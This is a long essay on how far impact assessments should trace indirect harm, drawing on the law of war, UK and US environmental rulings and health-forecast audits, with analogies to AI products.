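The International Law Association's study group set no time limit on the effects a commander must consider. Gillard also sees no basis for excluding a harm merely because it is distant in space or time. She adds that a longer causal chain gives others more opportunity to intervene, which makes the harm harder to foresee. Environmental law has tests of causation for deciding where a chain stops, but the Protocol contains none.

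The United States, which has not ratified the Protocol, takes a narrower view. The December 2016 edition of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual limits the comparison to "immediate or direct harms" that foreseeably result from an attack. Commanders may leave out remote harms, partly because these are so difficult to predict. For example, they must count patients in a connected hospital if a power cut would kill them very soon after the attack, but they need not count the income a dead soldier's family loses, the jobs lost at a bombed tank factory, or the chance that a dud munition injures civilians much later.

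The legal scholar Cotter, whom Kanetake cites, finds no consistent principle in these examples, whether based on timing, type of harm or the likelihood of local help. The hospital deaths are themselves indirect. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both would exclude the lost income and jobs, which are not deaths, injuries or damage to objects. They still disagree about slow physical harm, such as the injuries from the dud.

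The manual gives two reasons for leaving duds out: the risk is hard to assess, and whoever controls the territory should protect people from unexploded weapons. The first reason is weak because humanitarian organisations have published data on how often munitions fail and how the duds harm civilians, which makes this one of the easier delayed harms to estimate. Gillard accepts that the injuries will depend on when people return, whether anyone marks the area and whether civilians heed the warnings, but she treats these as factors in the forecast, not reasons to forgo one. The second reason is better, but it confuses who should prevent a harm with whether the attacker can foresee it.

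Kanetake replies more generally that difficulty changes as data accumulate, so it cannot justify a permanent exclusion. American practice also varies. A State Department digest for 2014 advises parties to a conflict to consider the risk of "cascading effects" on civilians before a cyberattack.

There is still something in the American worry, because reasonable foreseeability leaves a great deal to judgement.

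### Kolb's four checks

Kolb divides that judgement into four checks. The commander considers whether the indirect harm would be excessive, whether it is reasonably foreseeable, whether civilians could replace or repair what they lose, and how probable the harm is. The last two affect the first, because harm is less likely to be excessive if civilians can quickly replace or repair what they lose, or if the harm is unlikely to happen.

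Kolb sorts his cases into easy and hard ones. One easy case is a station outside Aleppo, Syria, that supplied drinking water through aqueducts. It was in a desert area with little other water, and there were military targets nearby. One hard case is the theatre in Mariupol, Ukraine, a centre for distributing food, water and medicine that Russian forces hit in March 2022. The checks concern only the loss of that aid, not the deaths inside the theatre or whether it was a lawful target.

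| Check | Aleppo's water supply | Mariupol's theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Excess | Clear for Kolb: a whole city could lose its drinking water | Doubtful: it depends on how much aid stopped, and for how long |
| Foreseeability | High: even an "untalented commander" could learn what the station was for | Likely: people carried supplies in and out in plain view |
| Replacement or repair | Poor: the area had little other water | Unknown: another building might have served |
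| Probability | High: damage to the station or aqueducts would cut the supply | Unknown, for the same reason |

The check on replacement distinguishes the two cases more than any other check, and an assessor could easily forget it. It also requires local knowledge, such as the size of Mariupol's other buildings and their distance from the main roads. Kolb's verdict on Aleppo is surely right for most targets, but it is a little quick, because excess is judged against the value of the military targets and he does not say how valuable they were.

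If the checks leave real doubt, the commander may still attack and does not have to assume the worst. Kolb adds that Western commanders seldom do so where massive harm to civilians is even remotely possible, because of public opinion and stricter national rules. An assessor of an AI system has less excuse for going ahead despite such doubt, because a company can usually postpone a launch for a month to find out more, whereas a military target may have moved by then.

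### How experience widens what is foreseeable

The link between foreseeability and past experience is the part of this law that would be most useful in an impact assessment. Robinson and Nohle base foreseeability on past practice, empirical research, lessons learned and publicly available information, so the range of harms a commander must consider grows as people study earlier attacks. Zeitoun and Talhami, whose work Kanetake describes, have begun to organise this evidence. They classify the effects of explosive weapons on city services by the type of infrastructure, the extent of the damage, the area over which the effects spread and the time needed to restore the service. They also look at how resilient the service was before the attack.

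In one of Kolb's training exercises, a commander expects an attack to cause slight damage to a power station and assumes that engineers will repair it quickly. An exceptional shortage of spare parts delays the repair, and civilians suffer much more than the commander expected. Kolb considers this harm unforeseeable and the attack lawful. But the same kind of harm can become foreseeable once the case is known, because the next commander has a reason to find out whether spare parts are available, especially in a country under sanctions.

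The Protocol also requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to assess whether the harm would be excessive. Many states have declared that they will judge commanders only on the information available at the time. This protects a commander who acted honestly under time pressure, but it should not protect one who avoided finding out. Under the same principle, a benefits office that suspends payments by software could no longer call eviction unforeseeable once somebody had published cases in which other offices' suspensions led to evictions, even if none of its own staff had ever seen one.

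All this depends on records, and Hawija is a discouraging example. The commander of the Dutch detachment suspected civilian deaths as soon as he saw the video of the attack. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike and Lays Out Further Reforms* (2025), he still answered "no" to the question about suspected civilian harm on the official form because he had no hard evidence. The Dutch public learned of the country's role only in October 2019. The defence ministry told the commission that it had overwritten video from the morning after the strike, but found the video at an air base in March 2025.

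In 2018 the US military changed its targeting method to drop a preset limit on expected civilian deaths, partly because of its own investigation of Hawija. But outsiders could not learn from the case while its details were secret.

The rule would serve an AI assessor badly, partly because it applies to a single attack. Gillard explains that states understand an attack as larger than one strike but smaller than a whole campaign. In Iraq in 1991, a planner considering one power station could have reasoned that the others would carry the load, and the planner for the next station could have reasoned the same way, until 15% of the capacity was left. Kolb describes the same problem in space. Destroying one military satellite adds little to the debris already in orbit, but the debris from destroying many would at some point become excessive, and nobody can say exactly when.

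The proportionality rule also counts only civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. A family that loses its flat after a benefits office suspends a payment has suffered none of these, so a commander could lawfully give that loss no weight, however easy it was to foresee.

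## An oil well in Surrey and a railway in Utah

Environmental law counts a much wider range of harms than the law of war, and judges have developed tests for how far down a causal chain it reaches. Its main tool is the environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of how a proposed project, such as a mine or an airport, would affect its surroundings. The study must be finished before the authorities approve the project. In 2024 and 2025, the highest courts of the United Kingdom and the United States each ruled on whether an EIA must cover the effects of the oil that a project would help bring to market, and they reached nearly opposite answers.

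### What an EIA has to cover

Schiff and Yates suggest in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the modern era of environmental law began on New Year's Day 1970, when President Richard Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and that this era ended for NEPA with the ruling on the Utah railway. NEPA requires federal agencies to assess the effects of major federal projects and consider less damaging alternatives. Britain's rules came later, from an EU directive that Britain wrote into its planning law and kept after leaving the EU.

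Under both laws the duty is procedural. Unlike a commander deciding on an attack, a council may approve an oil well that it knows will do excessive damage, provided it has studied the damage first. Including an effect in an EIA doesn't commit anyone to stopping the project, so an EIA can include more effects than a proportionality assessment can.

In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality defined the effects that an American EIA had to cover. Direct effects happened at the same time and place as the action that caused them. Indirect effects came later or farther away but were still reasonably foreseeable, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR § 1508.8* (1998) they could include growth that the action induced. A new road could therefore count as a cause of the suburb that grew up along it and of the suburb's effects on local air and water. Under *40 CFR Part 1508*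 (2010), a cumulative impact was the effect of an action added to the effects of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever took them.

These definitions separate direct from indirect effects by distance in time and space, regardless of how many steps link cause and effect, so a cancer that appears ten years after a badly set X-ray would be indirect. The distinction hardly mattered in practice, because agencies had to study both kinds of effect. The definition of cumulative impact mattered more. A similar rule for AI would require the benefits office and the tax office in the earlier example to count each other's checks.

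The Department of Energy's *40 CFR 1500-1508 CEQ Regulations Implementing Procedural Provisions NEPA* notes that revised rules replaced these definitions from 14 September 2020. The revised rules dropped the separate categories. The Council restored the categories in 2022, repealed all its NEPA rules in 2025 and made the repeal final in January 2026. Agencies must still follow the statute, which since 2023 has referred to "reasonably foreseeable" effects but does not define indirect or cumulative ones.

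### The oil well at Horse Hill

In 2018 Horse Hill Developments applied to Surrey County Council for permission to extract oil from six wells near Horley over about 20 years. The council had advised the company to consider the warming effect of the oil itself, but the company assessed only the gases released inside the site boundary. It put these at 140,958 tonnes of carbon dioxide over the life of the project and described their effect on the climate as "negligible". The council accepted this assessment and granted permission in September 2019. Sarah Finch, who lives near the site, challenged the decision on behalf of a local campaign group.

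The missing figure was easy to calculate. For the court case, a council officer multiplied the expected output of 3.3 million tonnes of oil by a published factor of 3.22 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of oil. The result was 10.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 75 times the figure in the EIA.

In June 2024, in *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council*, three of the five UK Supreme Court judges held that the council had acted unlawfully by leaving out the emissions from burning the oil. Both sides had accepted that if the company extracted the oil, somebody would inevitably refine and burn it, and Lord Leggatt's majority judgment depends heavily on this fact. Extraction was both necessary and sufficient for the emissions, which Lord Leggatt considered the strongest possible causal connection. It made no difference how many steps came in between or how far away they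 happened.

Lord Leggatt rejected the company's argument that the burning was outside its control. He said the company controlled it completely, because nobody can burn oil that stays in the ground. The company had also argued that planners could leave the later stages to other regulators, but an authority that expects somebody else to prevent a harm still has to describe it, so that the public can judge whether the expectation is realistic. In any case, nobody could name a regulator who would stop the oil being burned.

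The Court of Appeal had thought that each council could decide for itself whether the link between a well and the burning of its oil was close enough. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, all five judges rejected this, because two councils could then give opposite answers about identical wells and both be right. Their conclusion matters for any kind of assessment. Councils still have some discretion, because reasonable people can differ on whether an effect is likely and whether it is significant.

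### Why oil counts and steel may not

David Holgate, the High Court judge who first heard the case, had worried about how far this reasoning would extend. If a well causes the emissions from its oil, a steelworks might have to assess the emissions from every car that contains its steel, and a factory that makes aircraft parts might have to assess the emissions from flights.

Lord Leggatt thought these cases were different. Emissions from the use of steel depend on many later decisions about what to make from it and how to use the product. When a council decides whether to permit a steelworks, nobody can say which emissions are likely or meaningfully estimate them. A part for an aircraft raises a further doubt, because it may contribute too little to the finished aircraft to justify attributing emissions from its flights to the factory. By contrast, oil remains the same kind of object when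 it is refined, and its main use is known in advance.

The contrast comes from a rule about evidence. The directive requires developers to assess "likely" effects, and Lord Leggatt held that nobody can rationally call an effect likely without evidence, so conjecture has no place in an EIA. He added that a developer doesn't have to assess an effect for which there is no evidence, but that the lack of evidence doesn't make the effect unlikely.

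Two other cases he discussed help show which effects an assessment must cover. In *Squire*, an English case about a large chicken farm, the Court of Appeal required an assessment of the smell and dust from manure that would be spread partly on other people's land, which makes the manure comparable to the oil. In an Irish case, objectors wanted the EIA for a cheese factory to cover the production of its milk, 450 million litres a year, or about 4.5% of the national supply. The planning authority found that existing farms would produce the milk anyway. The Irish Supreme Court accepted that the extra demand might lead farmers to keep more cows, but considered the link too speculative to measure. Lord Leggatt agreed with that reasoning, which puts the extra cows in the same category as the cars made from steel.

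The cheese case also points to a limitation of the 10.6 million tonnes, which is a gross figure. If the Surrey oil stayed in the ground, drivers would presumably buy much of the same fuel elsewhere, so the net effect of the wells is smaller, perhaps a lot smaller. Even as a gross figure, it is probably too high. Lord Sales, who dissented, noted that some of the refined oil would probably go into manufacturing and petrochemicals, and oil that becomes plastic is not burned as fuel. Neither point undermines the ruling, since an estimate that was, say, a third too high would still be far better than "negligible". But an assessor who wants to know what a project changes should report the net effect too.

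### The dissent

Lord Sales, joined by Lord Richards, thought that emissions from the use of a product are a matter for national policy. Governments set carbon budgets, decide which industries must cut emissions first and negotiate with other countries over who accounts for what. A county council can't do any of this. If it refused permission because of emissions from cars in other countries, it would be overriding the government, and if it would never refuse for that reason, it had no use for information about those emissions. He also objected to assessing the same emissions twice, once for the well and again for a new refinery. He thought EU legislators would have been explicit if they had meant to impose such a large duty.

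The majority answered that an EIA serves the public as well as the official who signs the permission, because it lets people argue from accurate figures even if national policy makes approval almost certain. Lord Leggatt added that councils already take into account the clean electricity a proposed wind farm would supply, though most of it is used elsewhere, so it would be odd to ignore the corresponding harm from an oil well. He saw no difficulty in assessing the same effect twice, since one effect can have two causes. This seems right to me in the narrow sense that counting a harm twice does little damage if both readers know about it, whereas a harm that each assessor leaves to the other is never counted.

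Critics who worry about workability have a better case. JD Supra's *Significant Implications for Environmental Assessment of Major Projects* warns that the ruling complicates an already complex process, but advises readers not to overstate this, because few projects lead as inevitably to one result as an oil well does. The court addressed the concern with the evidence rule, which lets a developer leave out anything that nobody can meaningfully estimate. That rule settles the steel and cheese examples, but not the cases between those and oil. Mayer (2025), in *A duty to assess an oil project's downstream greenhouse gas emissions*, sees a global consensus emerging on fossil-fuel projects but many open questions about how far other indirect emissions must be assessed. The next developer is also unlikely to concede that the disputed effect is inevitable.

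### The railway in the Uinta Basin

The American case concerned a proposed railway of about 88 miles to connect the Uinta Basin, an oil-producing area of Utah, to the national rail network. A group of seven Utah counties applied for approval to the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses new railways. The Board's EIA ran to more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, still found it inadequate, partly because the Board had not fully studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil at the other end.

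The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 on 29 May 2025, with Justice Neil Gorsuch taking no part, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of the eight. Arnold & Porter's *SCOTUS Issues a Course Correction on NEPA in Seven County* (2025) describes his two independent reasons for leaving out the drilling and refining. They are separate projects, which breaks the chain of proximate causation (the legal test for whether a cause is close enough to count), and the Board has no regulatory authority over oil wells or refineries.

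Kavanaugh also told courts to defer to an agency's choices about the scope and depth of an EIA if they fall within a "zone of reasonableness". According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, even a court that finds a serious gap in an EIA can send the study back for more work and leave the approval in force. Under British law, which is much stricter, a developer can't rescue a defective EIA by showing that a proper one would have led to the same decision.

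Some indirect effects still fall under NEPA after the ruling. Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven Counties Decision* (2025) interprets the ruling as dividing indirect effects into two groups. The agency may still have to study harm to fish many miles away if it comes from erosion caused by building the railway, because no other party's project comes in between. But it can leave out drilling that an oil company does because of the railway.

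Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result with a shorter argument. She wrote that the result "follows inexorably from our precedent", as quoted by the law firm Fredrikson. The main precedent was a 2004 case about Mexican trucks. The president had decided to let the trucks into the country, and an agency that could only set safety rules for them did not have to study their exhaust, because it had no power to keep them out. Sotomayor reasoned that the Board likewise had no power to reject a railway because of what others would do with the goods it carried.

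Sotomayor's test depends on whether the agency could refuse its own project because of the harm, while Kavanaugh's depends on whether the agency regulates the later project that does the harm. The two can give different results when, for example, an agency may refuse a gas pipeline on any ground of public interest but has no say over power stations. Kavanaugh's reasoning lets that agency ignore the emissions from a new power station at the end of the pipe, but Sotomayor's probably doesn't. Surrey County Council could refuse the wells, so Sotomayor's test might well have required it to count the emissions from burning the oil.

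### Is the causal argument sound?

Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) argues that Kavanaugh's account of causation departs from ordinary proximate cause, and so from the "reasonably foreseeable" standard that Congress wrote into NEPA in 2023. In most areas of law, another person's act doesn't break the chain of causation if it could be expected. In *Finch*, Lord Leggatt gave the example of a company that stored diesel in a tank with no lock on its tap. A stranger opened the tap, and the diesel ran into a river. The House of Lords held that the company had caused the pollution, because such interference is an ordinary occurrence. Drilling for oil beside a railway built largely to carry oil is surely more ordinary than a stranger opening a tap.

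I think the critics are right about foreseeability, but it is easier to foresee that drilling will increase than to estimate by how much.

The extra drilling depends on oil prices, on other ways of moving the oil and on permits that the companies don't yet have. Under Lord Leggatt's test, burning whatever oil the trains carry looks like burning the Surrey oil, while the extra wells look more like the extra cows. A British court might therefore have required a rough estimate of the effects of burning the oil, but not of the effects of the extra wells.

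Defenders of the ruling point mostly to delay and cost. The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* predicts that the ruling will shorten some projects by years and make them cheaper. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction Courts Should Listen* cites a gold mine in Alaska that started production 17 years late because of NEPA reviews and lawsuits. Two of the lawyers named in that article had represented a mining association in the case, and one mine is weak evidence about the average project. Still, if a 3,600-page review can't protect an approval in court, agencies have a strong reason to write longer reviews that few people will read.

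This is a strong argument for deference and for leaving approvals in force while an agency repairs its study, but a weaker one for the causal rule. The first two changes alone would have removed much of the litigation risk, and an agency could then have covered the drilling in a few pages with a rough range.

### What courts and agencies have done since

Freeths' *The Finch case and its potential effects* reports that the ruling quashed the Surrey permission. In September 2024 Holgate, whose reasoning the Supreme Court had rejected, also quashed permission for a coal mine near Whitehaven in Cumbria. In January 2025 a Scottish court held that the government had unlawfully approved the Rosebank and Jackdaw oil and gas fields without assessing the emissions from burning the oil and gas. Government guidance in June 2025 then told offshore developers how to estimate these "scope 3" emissions,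 which come from sources that a company doesn't own or control. By December 2025 there was enough new law on the subject for barristers at 39 Essex Chambers to write a paper about it, *The Latest on Scope 3 Emissions* (2025).

The Court of Appeal has also clarified the limits of *Finch*. In *R (Boswell) v Secretary of State for Energy Security and Net Zero*, Lindblom, Stuart-Smith and Holgate (2025) considered a gas-fired power station that would capture much of its carbon dioxide. The objector relied on *Finch*, but nobody claimed that the EIA had left out any emissions. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal emphasises that environmental rule of law is not concerned* explains that, for the judges, *Finch* governs what an EIA must cover, but the decision-maker still judges whether an effect is significant. A minister can therefore approve a project after disclosing millions of tonnes of emissions and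 judging them insignificant.

Local planners have a larger role in addressing climate change than Lord Sales's argument might suggest. Under planning policy text in 39 Essex Chambers' *Environment and Energy Seminar* (2026), plan-makers should propose patterns of development that help to cut emissions, and can assess how different options affect future emissions to inform their choice.

In the United States, several federal departments rewrote their NEPA procedures at the end of June 2025, a month after the ruling. The Council's rules were already gone by then. In August the D.C. Circuit relied on the ruling to uphold the approval of a gas pipeline to a power station in Tennessee. ACOEL, a college of environmental lawyers, expects far fewer full EIAs, but notes that agencies may still study the effects of other people's projects and that judicial deference should protect them if they do.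 How much an American EIA covers now depends a good deal on who runs the agency.

### Applying the tests to AI products

Neither ruling governs software, so the comparison with AI is an analogy. A system sold for one purpose is like oil, because its maker knows what customers will do with it, while a general-purpose model is like steel, because other firms can build almost anything from it.

Suppose the benefits office bought its software from a vendor and suspends 10,000 payments a year. In other offices' records, 2% of claimants lose their homes within a year of a suspension, compared with 0.5% of similar claimants whose payments continue. The office should expect about 150 additional evictions a year. These figures are invented, but with real ones the evictions would be likely and possible to estimate, which is all Lord Leggatt's rule requires.

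| Test | Software that suspends benefits | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| *Finch*: does evidence show that the harm is likely, and can anyone estimate it? | Yes, if offices have followed earlier claimants | Usually not before release |
| *Seven County*: does a separate project come in between? | Unclear: a landlord's decision to evict is a separate act but hardly a project | Yes: each customer's product |
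| *Seven County*: does the assessor have authority over whoever does the harm? | No: the office doesn't regulate landlords | Partly: the developer can set terms of use and cut customers off |
| Sotomayor: could the assessor refuse to go ahead because of the harm? | Yes | Yes |

The two courts looked for control at different points in the chain. Lord Leggatt found it at the start, where the company decides whether to extract any oil. Kavanaugh looked for it at the later step that does the damage. An AI developer nearly always controls whether to release a model but often doesn't control the later step that causes harm, so a rule based on Kavanaugh's reasoning would excuse most indirect harm from AI. Sotomayor's reasoning would excuse very little of it, because the Board was legally obliged to disregard what the trains would carry, whereas no law obliges a company to release a model.

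The comparison with steel is imperfect because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can study what people use it for and then change it, whereas a steelmaker doesn't see what customers do with its steel after delivery. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can probably predict quite well what share of them will ask about medical symptoms, even though nobody can predict what a particular customer will ask. Lord Leggatt excused the steelworks because the council lacked the evidence when it had to decide, but a developer with a year of usage records for one model has much less of an excuse when it assesses the next.

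The evidence rule could also reward a developer for not investigating a harm, since a harm that nobody has studied remains conjecture. The EU directive partly guards against this by judging developers against current knowledge and telling authorities to request further information where they need it. Estimating the harm in Surrey took one multiplication, because somebody had already published the conversion factor. To estimate evictions per thousand suspended payments, an office would first have to follow its claimants for a year.

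## Health and environmental forecasts checked against what happened

Forecasts of harm to people are seldom checked as directly as the factor that converts tonnes of oil into tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is reliable because chemists can burn oil and measure the gas. Public health specialists regularly make such forecasts, often about harm that arises through several steps, and a few researchers have checked whether they came true.

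Health forecasters' main tool is the health impact assessment (HIA), which estimates how a decision, usually one made outside the health service, such as building a road or changing a tax, will affect people's health. According to *Quantitative Health Impact Assessment* (Veerman, 2007), the method grew partly out of experience with dams and irrigation schemes in developing countries, which gave malaria mosquitoes places to breed. Malaria was a side effect of projects meant to supply water and electricity, so HIA has dealt with indirect harm from the start.

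### From a policy to an illness

To quantify how a policy will affect health, an assessor first estimates how it will change people's exposure to factors such as low income, cold housing, a poor diet or a lack of services. The assessor then estimates how much illness the new level of exposure will cause.

For the second step, epidemiologists use the potential impact fraction, the proportional change in cases of a disease that follows from a change in exposure. The calculation is short if people are either exposed or not. Let p be the share of people exposed, and let RR be the relative risk, meaning how many times as likely exposed people are to fall ill as everyone else. The population's burden factor is its average risk compared with that of a population without the exposure:

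burden factor = 1 + p × (RR − 1)

potential impact fraction = (burden factor before − burden factor after) ÷ burden factor before

Suppose a city cuts its grants for home insulation, the share of residents in cold, damp homes rises from 30% to 40%, and people in such homes are 1.5 times as likely as others to develop a chest disease. The burden factor rises from 1.15 to 1.20, and the fraction is −0.043. The fraction is the share of cases prevented, so a negative value means more cases, in this example about 4% more. If the city had 1,150 cases a year before the cut, it should expect 1,200 afterwards.

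Both inputs could be wrong. People in damp homes may also smoke more, so damp may not explain the whole difference in risk. If the true relative risk is 1.2, the city would have about 22 extra cases instead of 50. Or the relative risk may be right, but if many residents pay for insulation themselves and the share in damp homes rises only to 33%, the city would have 15 extra cases. Epidemiologists have studied the relative risks of many common exposures for decades, but the rise from 30% to 40% depends on how landlords and tenants in one city react to one policy. The forecast of people's responses is therefore usually weaker than the estimate of relative risk.

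The fraction also doesn't show when the cases will appear. Veerman used it in a life table, a model that follows a population through each year of age and allows for people who avoid one disease and later die of another. His version still estimated the size of an effect but not its timing. Forecasting the timing requires a dynamic model and data on how long each disease takes to develop.

*DYNAMO-HIA* presents a dynamic model of this kind. In a Swedish example about alcohol, the model estimated slightly fewer excess deaths than an older statistical method, partly because its relative risks covered only the effect of people's own drinking and so left out deaths such as that of a pedestrian hit by a drunk driver. Many assessors still use simpler methods that cannot show change over time, according to a 2025 review, *Quantitative Health Impact Assessment of Environmental Exposures Linked to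 Urban Transport*.

Most assessors do not quantify the effects they predict. Veerman, Barendregt and Mackenbach (2005), in *Quantitative health impact assessment*, reviewed 98 assessments, mostly British. Assessors estimated a change in exposure in 17 of them and an effect on health in 16. Only five covered every exposure the assessors considered relevant. Fourteen of the 16 dealt only with causes close to the illness, such as pollutants and traffic, while the other two included the effects of income or jobs. Most of the 16 left the forecast period unclear, and few expressed uncertainty more precisely than with a word like "about".

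Two of the reviewed assessments suggest that considering only the nearest causes can leave out most of the effect. One covered an oil pipeline from Chad through Cameroon, and the other a port extension at Southampton.

| Project | Pathway | Estimated deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | More lorries, more road accidents | 2.5 more |
| Pipeline | More malaria | 3 more |
| Pipeline | New sexual contacts, more HIV | 70 more |
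| Port | More air pollution, more respiratory disease | 0.01 more |
| Port | More jobs, less unemployment | Just over 3 fewer |

An assessment that covered only the lorries would have found about 3% of the pipeline's estimated deaths. The figures are rough. For road deaths, for example, the assessor multiplied American accident rates by ten to allow for the state of the roads. But the figures were meant to rank the problems, and 70 would still be far above 3 even if it were several times too high.

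The port case is less reassuring because whether the port would save lives depends almost entirely on the link between unemployment and death, which the assessor took from a single long-term study. Other assessors cited the same study and concluded that the size of the effect was hard to estimate.

Parry and Stevens (2001), in *Prospective health impact assessment*, noted that none of the published British case studies of health impact assessment had reported whether its predictions were accurate. They thought the methods too weak to predict even the direction of an effect with confidence.

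### A hypermarket in Glasgow

In November 2001 the retailer Tesco opened a hypermarket in Springburn, one of the poorest parts of Glasgow. A popular idea in British policy at the time was that people in such areas ate badly partly because local shops sold little fresh food. If so, a new store should lead people to eat more fruit and vegetables, and eventually to less disease. Researchers in Leeds had found some support for this, though they had no comparison group. After a Tesco superstore opened in a deprived part of that city, people who switched to it ate between a quarter and half a portion more fruit and vegetables a day.

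In *Validating Health Impact Assessment*, Petticrew, Cummins and colleagues (2007) describe a study of a new hypermarket in Springburn, a deprived area of Glasgow. They did not forecast its effects but surveyed residents just before it opened and again a year later, both in Springburn and in Shettleston, an equally deprived area without a new hypermarket. Fruit and vegetable consumption in Springburn rose by about a third of a portion a day, roughly what someone who expected the store to improve diets would have hoped for, but it rose by a similar amount in Shettleston.

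*Reducing inequalities in health and diet*, by Cummins, Findlay and colleagues, reports a rise of 0.29 portions a day in Springburn and 0.44 in Shettleston. After adjustment for age, sex, education, employment and earlier diet, the estimated effect of the store was −0.10 portions a day, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.40. A researcher who studied only Springburn would have credited the store with a change that was probably happening across the city.

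The study is weaker evidence that the store had no effect, because the researchers could not distinguish a small benefit from none. Only 31% of the Springburn respondents made it their main food shop. If each of them had eaten as much extra as the Leeds switchers did, the area's average would have risen by only 0.08 to 0.16 portions, which is well inside the confidence interval. The sample was also limited, since about 15% of households answered the first survey and 412 people answered both.

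Glasgow already had plenty of food shops, and about half of the shoppers who switched to the new store had previously used another superstore. A new store might have had a larger effect in a neighbourhood with nowhere else to buy vegetables.

Some later research agrees with the Glasgow result. *Examining the effectiveness of place-based interventions to improve public health*, a review of reviews, includes a study with a low risk of bias on the effects of a new supermarket. It found no difference in fruit and vegetable consumption, but people in the neighbourhood consumed fewer calories overall. An assessor who had forecast better diets and then counted only fruit and vegetables would have recorded a failure and missed a possible benefit.

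Cummins and colleagues also looked for a less obvious pathway, in which a large investment raises morale in a neglected area. Residents who switched to the store were much less likely than others to have poor psychological health a year later, even after adjustment. That fits the idea, but the group included only 66 people, all of whom had chosen to switch, so something else in their lives may explain both the switch and their better psychological health.

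Petticrew and colleagues then gave about 45 master's students in public health a description of the development and the area, along with a standard health impact assessment (HIA) guide, but not the results. They asked the students to predict effects on diet, jobs, social life, traffic, noise and more. The students generally got the range and nature of the effects right, but few predicted that diet would not change.

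The researchers ran this as a teaching exercise and published no scores, so it is only weak evidence of how professionals would do. But the mistake is easy to make. The guide had students enter each impact in a grid and mark it positive or negative, and anyone filling in such a grid is looking for effects. Theory and the Leeds study also both suggested that diets would improve, so a student who wrote "none" would have had to contradict both.

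### The lockdown forecasts

In March 2020 five public health specialists in Scotland took one week to assess how a lockdown against COVID-19 would affect people's health, apart from slowing the virus. They finished on 20 March, before the restrictions began. A Welsh team of six worked from April to 11 May, interviewed 15 people from affected organisations and reviewed more of the literature.

*Predicted and observed impacts of COVID-19 lockdowns* (Green, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) compared both sets of predictions with data up to December 2021. Nearly everything had moved in the predicted direction. People lost income, especially those who already had little. Patients with other illnesses got less care, gaps between schoolchildren widened, and domestic abuse increased. Car traffic fell, then recovered faster than public transport use because people were reluctant to return to buses and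 trains.

This record is better than Parry and Stevens would have expected, and the forecasts were useful. A minister who read in March 2020 that confining families at home might lead to violence could have funded refuges before the cases appeared. But many of the directions were easy to guess. Nobody would have predicted that closing most workplaces would raise incomes, so getting that direction right shows little forecasting skill.

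Green and colleagues did not test whether the teams had judged the severity of the effects correctly. A government can seldom act on the predicted direction of an effect alone, because nearly every policy harms someone and ministers need to know whether the harm will affect a thousand people or a million. The Scottish team had estimated how many people each effect might reach, so at least some of its forecasts could have been tested more strictly.

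The comparison also cannot separate the effects of the lockdown from those of the pandemic. Without restrictions, people would still have avoided hospitals, worried about their health and stayed away from restaurants, so some of the lost income and much of the anxiety would have occurred anyway. Green and colleagues had no comparison group, and one would have been hard to find because the whole UK locked down at about the same time.

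Some of the predictions could hardly have failed. The Scottish team warned of a "potential for unrest", while the Welsh team expected crime to fall. Crime fell overall and there was no significant unrest, yet Green and colleagues mark both predictions as confirmed in their table of results. In the text, they say the Welsh prediction was more accurate. The Welsh team based this prediction on police reports from the first weeks of the lockdown, so the team was partly describing what had already begun.

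Both teams expected older people's mental health to suffer more than other people's, but older people reported less anxiety and loneliness than the young, even though far more of them died of the virus. Neither team foresaw the damage that holidaymakers would do once people could travel only within the country. The Welsh team had listed the opportunity for local tourism but not the traffic, higher accommodation prices and environmental damage that came with it. This harm was among the more indirect ones because it depended on how people would respond after the restrictions eased.

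Several of the people who judged the forecasts had also written them. Green and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the two teams had worked independently and could check each other. That reduces the risk of bias a little, but members of both teams had reason to want HIA to be judged favorably.

The two assessments also bear on how much effort a forecast deserves. Parry and Stevens had proposed dropping the usual mid-sized HIA. Most projects would get a one-day meeting of experts using information already at hand, and a few would get a thorough study with new data, comparison populations and a follow-up. They admitted they had no hard evidence for this. The one-week Scottish assessment identified mostly the same effects as the longer Welsh one, which supports their proposal, but only for listing the directions of effects. The Welsh assessment gave more detail about likelihood and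 duration, which nobody has yet checked.

### Audits of environmental forecasts

Environmental assessments contain many more forecasts to check. The courts in the Surrey and Utah cases decided what an assessment must cover, a separate question from whether its predictions come true.

In *The Precision and Accuracy of U.S. Environmental Impact Statements* (1987), Paul Culhane checked 239 forecasts from 29 American assessments. Few were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly close to what happened. Many of the others were so vague that they would have fitted a wide range of outcomes.

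In *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (1991), Ralf Buckley tested only numerical predictions. He scored each one by dividing the smaller of the predicted and actual figures by the larger, so a forecast of 50 scored 50% whether the true figure was 25 or 100. The average score was 44%, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of about two. Forecasts that underestimated the harm were less accurate, averaging 33%, than those that matched or overestimated it, which averaged 53%.

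Wood, Dipper and Jones reported a more encouraging result in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000). Of the 865 predictions they examined from British assessments, 56% were auditable, meaning there was enough information to compare the prediction with the outcome. Of these, 79% were accurate or nearly so.

The 79% covers only the roughly 480 predictions that were tested, of which about 380 were accurate. Another 380 or so were never tested. Accuracy across the full set could be anywhere from 44%, if all the untested predictions were wrong, to 88%, if all were right. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but there is little reason to think that the untested predictions were as accurate as the tested ones. People tend to monitor what is easy to measure and happens soon, such as noise from a building site. A slow decline in a bird population,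 or illness among people who have since moved away, is more likely to go unchecked.

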